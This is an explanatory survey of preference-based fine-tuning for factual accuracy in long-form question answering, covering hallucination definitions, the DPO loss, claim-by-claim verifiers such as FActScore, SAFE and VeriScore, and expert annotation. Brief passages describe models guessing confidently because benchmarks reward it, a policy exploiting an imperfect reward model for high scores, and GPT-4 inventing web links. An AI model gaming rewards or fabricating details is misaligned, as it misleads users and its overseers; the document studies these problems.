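# Preference-based fine-tuning for factual accuracy in long-form question answering

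## Long answers, hallucination and preference training

Long-form question answering is the task of answering a question with one or more paragraphs. People use large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in a huge body of writing, to answer questions about a person's life, the symptoms of a stroke or the difference between copyright and trademark. The answers are usually fluent, but they also contain false statements, called hallucinations, and nothing in the wording marks them as false. The problem persists in current systems. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen frontier and open models in artificial environments whose facts are fully known. The frontier models reported directly observable facts almost without error, but still made mistakes when they had to recall information or predict the result of an action.

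Preference-based fine-tuning is one family of remedies. Developers take a model that already writes fluent answers, compare several of its answers for accuracy, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the more accurate kind becomes more likely. To do that they need a way to say which answer is more accurate, and for a paragraph this is awkward. Suppose someone asks what the Great Fire of London was, and a model produces this (invented) reply:

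> The Great Fire of London broke out in September 1666 in a bakery on Pudding Lane. It burned for about four days and destroyed the old St Paul's Cathedral. Inigo Jones designed the cathedral that replaced it. The fire also ended the plague that had struck the city the year before.

The date, the bakery, the four days and the loss of the cathedral are correct. The architect is wrong, because Christopher Wren designed the new St Paul's and Jones had been dead for fourteen years when the fire started. The sentence about the plague is harder to judge, because historians doubt the story but it is popular and a web search will turn up pages that support it.

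If a grader can only mark the reply right or wrong, "right" overlooks the error about Inigo Jones and "wrong" gives the reply the same score as one that gets everything wrong. Factual precision is the share of a reply's atomic claims (short statements with one fact each) that evidence supports. This reply scores four or five out of six, depending on whether the claim about the plague counts as supported. That is a better measure, but the opening sentence alone would score 100%. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism of older automatic metrics for generated text, which give a single number and so hide what kind of error an answer contains, how serious it is and where it occurs. They instead had experts mark the faulty phrases in answers to 698 questions. The experts' categories covered falsehoods, missing information, irrelevance, unhelpful references and false assumptions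 in the question itself.

### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed as models have been put to new uses. Machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation it came to cover any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an example of the resulting confusion in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation could call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open questions could call it true.

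Faithfulness is agreement with a document supplied to the model, and factuality is agreement with real-world facts. The Holmes reply is factual but unfaithful. Factuality is the standard that matters when there is no document, as is often the case in long-form question answering. The model then has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its weights without looking anything up.

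In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the input or with the model's training data, and treat factual error as a separate problem. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 who hosted the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo, it is wrong, but by their definition it has not hallucinated. They separate the two because the remedies differ. A model can fabricate less by declining to answer when unsure, without learning anything, whereas correcting an outdated answer requires new knowledge, for instance from retrieved documents.

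The distinction is sound but hard to apply from outside, since a checker can search Wikipedia but can seldom search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues build their test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. Work on tuning models for accuracy mostly uses the broad sense, in which a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to use the preference method described below to make long answers more accurate. It counts a statement as an error if it is incorrect or inconsistent with an authoritative text such as Wikipedia.

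Liu and colleagues offer a formal definition that fits either usage. It starts with a reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. In their example, a model answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels that explore alienation and surrealism. The claim about the novels is true, but the answer hallucinates because Jon Fosse won the prize. The London reply also hallucinates, and so would a reply with six errors. The definition doesn't measure how much an answer hallucinates, and a training method needs that measure.

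### Why predicting text does not reward truth

Language models are first pretrained to predict each next piece of text in a corpus, with a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that text. Tian and colleagues illustrate the effect of this loss with the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" The cellist was born in Paris, so a model that almost always continues with "idk, probably Paris?" is almost always right, but real documents rarely use that wording. If the corpus reads "He was born in Paris" and the model gives that wording a probability of one in a million, its loss is about 13.8. A second model that spreads its probability over a hundred wordings and places, including Antarctica, might give the corpus wording a probability of one in a hundred, for a loss of about 4.6. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.) Pretraining therefore favours the second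 model, even though it will sometimes answer Antarctica.

One might hope that a clean corpus would cure this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that it would not. They start from the observation that a generator of valid text can also serve as a judge of validity: call a string valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. They test this judge on a half-and-half mix of valid text and random errors, and prove that

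$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{judging error} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid strings and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability the model puts on the strings it would classify as valid and the share of real text they make up. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the middle term is small, and pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small too. If the corpus never mentions a person's birthday, no judge can tell the right date from the others, and the generator must make errors. A corollary is that if 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear exactly once, a base model (one fresh from pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

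The bound applies only to calibrated models. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors and has a large $\delta$, so later training could in principle remove hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because of how developers grade models. When a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know", and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for that response. Most of those benchmarks have short answers. In a long answer, the equivalent of a guess is an extra detail that the model is unsure of, and a grader who counts only correct statements never penalizes it.

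### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

In preference training, a model learns from comparisons between answers instead of imitating example answers. A developer samples two answers to the same question from the model, and a person or a program labels one as better. The question $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ form a preference pair (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose").

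The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns such labels into something a computer can fit. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

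Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind most chat assistants when preference work on factuality began, developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to earn high reward. They do not let it chase reward freely. The objective is

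$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, d_\theta(x,y) \,\big], \qquad d_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training (the reference model), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and the policy's own answers. The difference $d_\theta$ is the amount by which the policy has raised an answer's log-probability above the reference model's. Subtracting it penalises drift away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty the policy can wander into text where the reward model is no longer accurate, and collect high scores for answers nobody wanted.

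Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

in which $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) .$$

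$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same question, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the policy in place of $\pi^*$, ask that it make the observed labels as probable as possible, and the result is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, d_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

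where $d_\theta$ is the same difference as in the penalty and the average now runs over the preference pairs.

Here is the loss for one pair, with invented log-probabilities of a size normal for a paragraph (natural logarithms, summed over all the pieces of text in the answer):

| | Policy | Reference model | Difference $d_\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −118 | −120 | +2 |
| Rejected answer | −133 | −130 | −3 |

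With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$. Then $\sigma(0.5) = 0.6225$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.6225 = 0.474$. The loss was $\ln 2 = 0.693$ before training, when the policy and the reference model were identical and both differences were zero, so the policy has moved in the right direction on this pair.

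Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a larger adjustment for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler baseline without this weighting, the model's summaries degenerated into repetitions of the word "when". With the weighting, DPO did about as well as RLHF or better on summaries and dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

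Two properties of the loss matter for factual accuracy. First, it depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the policy's log-probabilities were −122 and −137, both answers would be less likely than under the reference model, but the loss would still be 0.474. Second, one label covers a whole answer. If the London reply is preferred to a reply with three errors, the update also raises the probability of the sentence about Inigo Jones.

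### From accuracy scores to a tuned model

DPO teaches a model whatever the preference labels reward, and its objective has no separate term for truth. Ordinary labels reward a mixture of qualities, of which accuracy is at best one. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the model learns that preference. In Sachdeva and colleagues' data, experts preferred GPT-4's answer to a human-written one about 81% of the time, which the researchers attributed partly to fluency. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues' appendix, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a DPO-trained model's answer on the American civil rights movement because it was more detailed, even though one of those details wrongly described African Americans as the country's dominant racial and ethnic group at the time. Ordinary preference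 training can still reduce some errors, and Kalai and colleagues credit it with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The alternative is to make accuracy the label. The work then has four steps:

1. Score each sampled answer for accuracy by checking its claims or sentences.
2. Turn the scores into a training signal.
3. Train the policy on that signal.
4. Test it on questions that played no part in the training.

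Tian and colleagues sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 well-known people and scored every biography automatically. In each of the 45 possible pairs per person, they marked the higher-scoring biography as preferred, leaving out ties. They then trained a model on these pairs with DPO and tested it on biographies of 59 other people, where the share of false claims fell by more than half. Scoring by hand would have been impractical. They cite an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for one such biography, and at that rate all 2,960 would have taken about 440 hours.

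Later methods change the second and third steps. Some mark the wrong phrases within an answer and use those marks in the loss. Others use the score directly as a reward in online reinforcement learning, which scores new answers from the policy as it changes. GRPO, which compares a group of new answers to the same question, is a common choice. Mistakes in the first step affect all of these methods. If the scorer finds a web page that credits the fire with ending the plague, training will favour that claim, and a test that uses the same scorer will count the result as an improvement.

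## Checking an answer claim by claim against retrieved evidence

Most methods for scoring long answers follow the same procedure. Tian and colleagues illustrate it with a short biography of Yo-Yo Ma in which most details are wrong. In it, Ma is a flutist who was born in Paris in 1951, began his career at ten, collaborates across genres, has performed at the Sydney Opera House, and has made many bestselling albums with the violinist Lang Lang.

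A language model (GPT-3.5 in this case) first splits the text into atomic claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues found in *FActScore* (2023) that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so whole sentences would be too coarse to check. The model then revises each claim to make sense on its own. For example, it replaces "He" with "Yo-Yo Ma" in "He has performed at the Sydney Opera House", because a useful search needs the name.

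Next, a program retrieves passages that are likely to bear on the claim, either from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or through a web search. A verifier, usually another language model, reads the claim alongside the passages and decides whether they support it. Tian and colleagues used Wikipedia and a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking. For the whole biography, the result might look like this (the split and the verdicts are illustrative):

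| Claim | Evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Ma was born in 1951 | He was born in 1955 | No |
| Ma was born in Paris | Paris | Yes |
| Ma is a flutist | He is a cellist | No |
| Ma collaborates across genres | He has recorded bluegrass and tango | Yes |
| Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House | Depends on the source | Yes or no |
| Lang Lang is a violinist | He is a pianist | No |
| Ma and Lang Lang have made numerous bestselling albums together | No sign of such albums | No |
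| Ma's career began at the age of ten | He played for President Kennedy at seven | No |

The biography's factual precision is then 3/8 (38%) if the retrieved text mentions a concert in Sydney and 2/8 (25%) if it doesn't. Ma has performed there, so the lower score would mean a true claim was counted as an error.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Tian and colleagues took this procedure from FActScore. For an answer $y$ with a set of atomic claims $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

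$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers, so refusals don't count against it. The formula assumes that the source settles every claim beyond debate, that all claims matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting them.

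Min and colleagues hired freelancers to check the claims in biographies of 183 people written by three systems. Average precision, the share of a biography's claims that were supported, was 42% for InstructGPT, 58% for ChatGPT, and 71% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer, and all three systems were less accurate near the end of a biography than near the start. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and cost about $4 each to check. When two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

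Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, and they report an error rate below 2%. This is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so a true claim that the verifier rejects can cancel out a false one that it accepts. No single version of the verifier stayed below 2% for all three systems. The version that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Another came within 0.8 points for PerplexityAI but was off by 5 to 7 points for the other two. Someone scoring a new model can't know in advance which version suits it, and Min and colleagues advise running both.

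FActScore measures only precision, which a model can raise by writing less. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses Google Search as its source and adds a measure of recall. Its companion LongFact is a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, written by GPT-4, that call for answers of several paragraphs. The evaluator chooses a number $K$, the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. If $S$ is the number of supported claims in the answer (its detail level), then

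$$P = \frac{S}{|A_y|}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

with a score of zero when $S = 0$. An answer gains nothing from supported claims beyond the $K$th, except through precision.

SAFE extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, then has a model rewrite the vague ones and remove those not worth checking. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticise both the extraction and the filtering. SAFE's extractor produced claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", and its filter removed some claims that it should have kept. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with any details of time and place needed to identify it. Its extractor receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. Each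 claim then serves as the Google query, and the verifier reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

Three raters compared claim lists from the two methods and judged that VeriScore's had more verifiable content in 334 of 360 judgements. In a separate test, three annotators used search results to label claims, and all three agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they had in common.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
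|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | All | All that pass a relevance filter | Verifiable ones only |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Score | Precision | $F_1@K$ | $F_1@K$ |
| Reported cost | $4 per biography, by hand | $1.70 per 100 claims for the instructions of two steps alone | About $2.60 per answer with commercial models |

The VeriScore figure is based on a bill of $1,038 for 400 answers by GPT-4o. Song and colleagues also fine-tuned open models to do the same work without the fees. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cut to under five seconds so that it could be used during training. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also builds on VeriScore and is designed to be faster.

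### Claims that lose their meaning

Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. Suppose an answer about Michael Jordan credits him with six NBA championships and a career teaching machine learning at Berkeley. A web search supports both claims, because one Michael Jordan won the championships and another taught at Berkeley, but no one person did both. A claim can also be too vague to check. Song and colleagues' annotators could not judge a claim about a 2019 systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine, because the claim did not identify the review.

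Claims that can't be understood on their own are common even when the extractor has a separate step for making them self-contained. In *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two annotators examined each of 4,467 units extracted from 160 answers. Both judged the unit verifiable and understandable alone in 83% of cases.

Very fine splitting can also give credit for trivial claims. From a sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, SAFE extracted the claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the evidence supports only the first two, the sentence scores 50%, even though "is a place" is uninformative. Fine splitting can also remove the part of a sentence that most needs checking. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Chuck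 Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without checking whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

VeriScore therefore keeps longer claims. They averaged 12 words in GPT-4's answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", against 7 for FActScore's claims about people. But longer claims are harder to verify, because a search snippet rarely covers every part. VeriScore also splits answers inconsistently. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran it twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

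Newer test sets let researchers measure extraction and verification separately. FastFact-Bench, which *ElementCheck* (2026) uses, has human labels for both steps on 400 answers that average 465 words.

### Missing, conflicting and outdated evidence

Failing to find support for a claim does not show that it is false, but FActScore and VeriScore give unsupported and contradicted claims the same label. In Song and colleagues' sample of 320 claims, annotators found support for 55% and a contradiction for 2.8%. For another 40%, the search results did not address some part of the claim. VeriScore's two-way scheme would label 144 of the claims unsupported, although the evidence contradicted only nine of them.

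The score therefore depends on how much the source covers. Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web. Passages from the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search results had supported. Measured precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. The choice of source affected the scores more than the choice among the five factuality training methods the study set out to compare.

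One remedy is to add a third verdict, "insufficient". The verifier in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, may call a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts it. If a claim gives a founding date of 1850 and the evidence gives 1920, the claim is refuted. If the evidence has no founding date, the verdict is "insufficient". A companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), reports an audit of 20,092 claims that used these verdicts. As the subjects became more remote from the starting point, the share of claims found true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed below 2%. The companion paper interprets this as a lack of outside evidence about remote subjects, not an increase in false statements by the model. That interpretation is too generous, because a verifier without evidence can't recognise false claims any more than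 true ones. The audit therefore doesn't show how many of the unverifiable claims were wrong.

If missing evidence counts as an error, training will discourage claims about obscure subjects, even true ones. If it doesn't, a model can invent details about those subjects without penalty.

Sources also conflict. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that listed one award for the director of the 2014 film *Kick* in a table but mentioned several in the text. Song and colleagues found conflicting search results for only 7 of their 320 claims, though conflict is probably more common on disputed subjects, such as whether the Great Fire ended the plague.

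Web pages also go out of date, and search results change, so the same answer can receive a different score a month later. *VeriFact* (2025) introduces FactRBench, a benchmark that includes stored copies of the web pages so that everyone checks against the same evidence. This makes scores repeatable, but the stored evidence gets older every year.

Some claims are unlikely to be settled by any page. Song and colleagues searched at length but found no evidence for or against the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. A historian might be able to judge that claim, and the next section covers claims that need an expert. Other claims depend on a standard the answer never states. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues mention the claim that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small". A search will find both bandwidths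 but not what counts as small.

Their evaluator, VERIFY, labels such claims undecidable. It refines its search query over five rounds before it reaches a verdict, and the researchers combine the verdicts in a hallucination score,

$$H = \frac{U + 0.5\,D}{\sqrt{V}},$$

where $U$ is the number of unsupported claims, $D$ the number of undecidable ones and $V$ the number of verifiable claims in the answer. The weight of one half is a compromise that they settled on after reading examples. When they computed plain precision instead, undecidable claims counted fully against the model. The largest Llama 3.1 model then scored no better than a version about a sixth of its size. It had fewer unsupported claims, but it was fonder of adjectives like "solid" and "well-known", which VERIFY usually marked as undecidable.

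### Recall without a known total

Recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, is hard to measure because nobody has a list of those facts for most questions. Min and colleagues use a short biography of Mary I of England to show why precision can't replace recall. The biography's account of her life ends when she is declared illegitimate, and it never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Every claim in it could be correct even though it leaves out the main event.

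$F_1@K$ doesn't need a list of every fact an answer should contain, because it measures recall against a target of $K$ supported claims. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for each type of question, which gave 32 for LongFact and 26 for biographies. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fixes $K$ at 64 for LongFact. Papers that use different values of $K$ can report very different scores for equally good answers. For example, an answer with 20 claims, of which 16 are supported, has a recall of 0.50 and an $F_1@K$ of 0.62 when $K = 32$, but a recall of 0.25 and an $F_1@K$ of 0.38 when $K = 64$.

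Setting $K$ to a median also makes the score depend on which models are compared. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models shifted $F_1@K$ by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a quota of claims rewards length even when a short answer would serve the reader better.

FactRBench replaces the quota with a list of reference facts for each question, so it can measure actual coverage. But someone or something has to compile that list, and an answer gets no credit for facts missing from it. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues left recall out of FactBench because nobody can list every fact that belongs in an answer to a request for film recommendations. Another option is to write a rubric for each question, as covered in the section on online reinforcement learning.

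A quota also doesn't measure whether the supported claims answer the question. VeriScore gives credit for true but irrelevant claims and for repeated ones. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual requests. These drops are upper limits, because people disagreed with nearly half of the filter's removals.

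Answers that contain no claims need a separate scoring rule. Amatya and colleagues gave them a precision of zero. One model, which mostly replied with a single word, therefore scored 10% on the general requests. Excluding its answers without claims would have raised the score to 78%.

### What verifier errors do to the score

Suppose that 80% of the claims in a set of answers are true, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The measured precision is

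$$0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.78 .$$

This looks like an excellent estimate, but the verifier has judged 14% of the claims wrongly. It has rejected 8% of all claims although they were true and accepted 6% although they were false, and these errors nearly cancel. At other levels of accuracy they don't:

| True precision | Measured precision |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
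| 0.20 | 0.42 |

The measured scores are closer together than the true ones. With these error rates, an improvement of 10 points appears as 6.

Preference training depends on the order of individual answers, so an accurate average score is not enough. If one answer has 16 true claims out of 20 and another has 14, the same verifier, making its mistakes independently, will score the worse answer higher about 22% of the time and tie the two about 16% of the time. Each reversed pair would train the policy towards the less accurate answer. Real mistakes cluster on complex claims and on subjects with little coverage rather than occurring independently, so sampling more answers to the same question won't average them out.

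Error rates of this size are realistic. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that MiniCheck, a small verifier, was 83% accurate on human-labeled biography claims, and GPT-4o was 84% accurate. In a study by Amatya and colleagues, two members of the team labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. The two annotators agreed on only 78%, so some of the disagreement comes from claims that are hard to judge.

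Among the audited claims on which both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Wrong rejections may therefore lower a score considerably. Amatya and colleagues measured a precision of 35% for biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, before any factuality training. If the audit's rates held for those biographies, the true precision would be about 57%. This correction is rough because the rates come from a small sample and exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed.

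Different evaluators can also disagree widely about the same model. On the hardest prompts in FactBench, GPT-4o's precision was 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with VERIFY and 87% with Factcheck-GPT, which falls back on its own model's memory when a search finds nothing. Part of the spread comes from how finely each evaluator splits the text. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then gave all four the same claims and compared the verdicts with human labels. Factcheck-GPT was generally the most accurate on single claims, while scores from VERIFY, their own system, correlated best with people's judgements of whole answers. Agreement on whole answers is closer to what preference training needs. In that training, an evaluator that relies on memory will also reward false claims that its own model and the policy have both learned.

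### Harder prompts and recent scores

By 2025, LongFact had become so easy for models that could consult retrieved documents that it no longer separated the best ones. Some of its prompts were also faulty. One was about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, long before the United States existed.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built FactBench from a million real chats between people and language models. They kept requests that were useful and whose answers a search could check, then selected the 1,000 that had produced the highest hallucination scores. The topics include travel itineraries, medical questions and graphics cards. The Hard tier contains 532 of these prompts, which they chose using answers from the strongest models in the collection.

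In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) object that 16% of those Hard prompts ask for opinions, such as which countries are strongest in a computer game. A low score on such a prompt may only mean that nobody can verify the answer. For their own set, they had Llama models write questions on Wikipedia topics and answer them with retrieved documents. They kept the questions on which measured precision was below 60%, and 39 people then edited or rejected the unsuitable ones. The final set has 10,156 prompts, including a Hard split of 421 on which a selection of Claude and GPT models had reached only about 50%.

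They tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all with retrieved documents. People judged the claims in 100 sentences per model on each prompt set, searching online for about 12 minutes per sentence:

| Prompt set | Approximate factual precision |
|---|---|
| LongFact | over 90% for most models |
| FactBench, Hard tier | 85% |
| FACTORY, all prompts | 75% |
| FACTORY, Hard split | 60% |

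Even with retrieval, people could find no support for about 40% of the claims in answers to the Hard prompts. This is partly because the Hard split consists of prompts on which leading models had already done badly. An automatic filter that keeps low-scoring prompts also tends to keep those with little evidence online. Human checking reduces this second problem but can't remove it, because a person who finds no page can't tell any better than the verifier whether a claim is false or just undocumented.

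FACTORY's prompts require specific details, such as the challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City and the team's results in league and cup. The researchers broke 100 Hard prompts into general questions about the people and things named in them, and put these questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without retrieval. The models did better than on the original prompts but still made many errors. The prompts were hard both because the models lacked some of the basic facts and because they had further trouble combining several.

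Neither the FACTORY comparison nor Amatya and colleagues' study is a reliable guide to the accuracy of the flagship models of late 2026. FACTORY's 60% describes the leading systems of mid-2025, using retrieval, on questions chosen to make them fail, and all six models have since been superseded. Amatya and colleagues' measurements are from October 2026, but they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, which scored 35% on biographies and 62% on general factual requests without search.

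## Claims that need an expert's judgement

An explanation can be wrong even when a search supports every claim in it. When asked why people can sleep through the night without going to the bathroom, GPT-4 wrote that the body produces less urine during sleep and that, additionally, the hormone vasopressin helps reduce urine production. An expert objected to "additionally" because the hormone is the reason the body produces less urine. As with the sentence about Chuck Norris, checking each claim separately would miss the faulty connection.

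The example comes from HaluQuestQA, a set of 698 questions whose answers Sachdeva and colleagues had experts annotate. The dataset contains several other kinds of fault that a lookup can't catch. One person asked why games look so bad below 60 frames per second when films run at 24. Both answers explained why, but the expert marked the question itself as faulty because most games run smoothly between 30 and 60. A checker that extracts claims only from the answer does not check the question's assumptions.

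An omission also gives a fact-checker no claim to look up. GPT-4 listed advantages of taking out a mortgage and of paying cash for a house. The expert pointed out that it had left out the disadvantages, such as the fees and the risk of losing the home if the owner falls behind on repayments.

Whether a simplification or analogy is acceptable depends on the reader. The experts' instructions give "carnivores only eat meat" as an example of a factual error because it oversimplifies animal nutrition. But the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum for simple explanations, and a web search can't settle how much simplification a layperson will tolerate. When someone asked why a 1,000 Mbps internet connection guarantees only 900, a Reddit user compared the missing capacity to the weight an envelope adds to a letter. The comparison fairly describes the addressing information that travels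 with the data, but the expert called the example terrible.

### How the experts marked the answers

Sachdeva and colleagues recruited experts through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They looked for native English speakers in Britain or the United States, aged 22 to 32, with an undergraduate or graduate degree in the relevant field. After a trial on ten questions per field, they kept three experts in each of seven fields and gave each expert 35 to 50 questions.

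Each question came with two answers in random order. One was the Reddit reply with the most upvotes, and the other came from a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which the researchers had told to write about as much as the Reddit user. The questions dated from November 2022 to March 2023, after GPT-4's training data ended. The experts marked about 1,800 spans (stretches of text) with five types of error, and gave a reason for each:

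| Error type | What the expert marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question misconception | A false assumption in the question | Prison food always has terrible nutrition |
| Factuality | An incorrect statement | Uranium is a fairly rare element |
| Relevance | Text that doesn't help to answer the question | A complaint about working with big technology companies |
| Completeness | Missing information or too little detail | Copyright explained only through a band's songs and artwork |
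| References | An unhelpful example, analogy or link | The comparison of internet data to a letter |

The types overlap in practice. One expert labelled an objection to an answer on diet sodas as a completeness problem, but the expert's reason was that artificial ingredients don't necessarily harm health, which disputes a factual claim.

The researchers turned the marks into scores. For factuality, relevance and completeness, the score is

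$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{sentences with an error of that type}}{\text{all sentences in the answer}},$$

and the score for references uses the same formula with references in place of sentences. A question scores 1 if it has no misconception and 0 otherwise. For the overall score, the researchers left out the question's score, added the other four to a preference score (1 for the answer that the expert preferred, 0 for the other), and rescaled the sum to lie between 0 and 1.

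Suppose an answer has eight sentences, all relevant, but one contains a factual error, three lack detail, and one of the answer's two references is unhelpful. It scores 0.875 for factuality, 0.625 for completeness, 1 for relevance and 0.5 for references, a total of 3. An expert's preference adds 1, so the same answer gets 0.80 (4 out of 5) if the expert preferred it and 0.60 if not.

Both the Reddit users and GPT-4 scored high on factuality and relevance and low on completeness and references. GPT-4 invented web links, while the Reddit users went off topic. GPT-4 scored better overall in every field. In technology and economics, about 40% of the questions contained a misconception.

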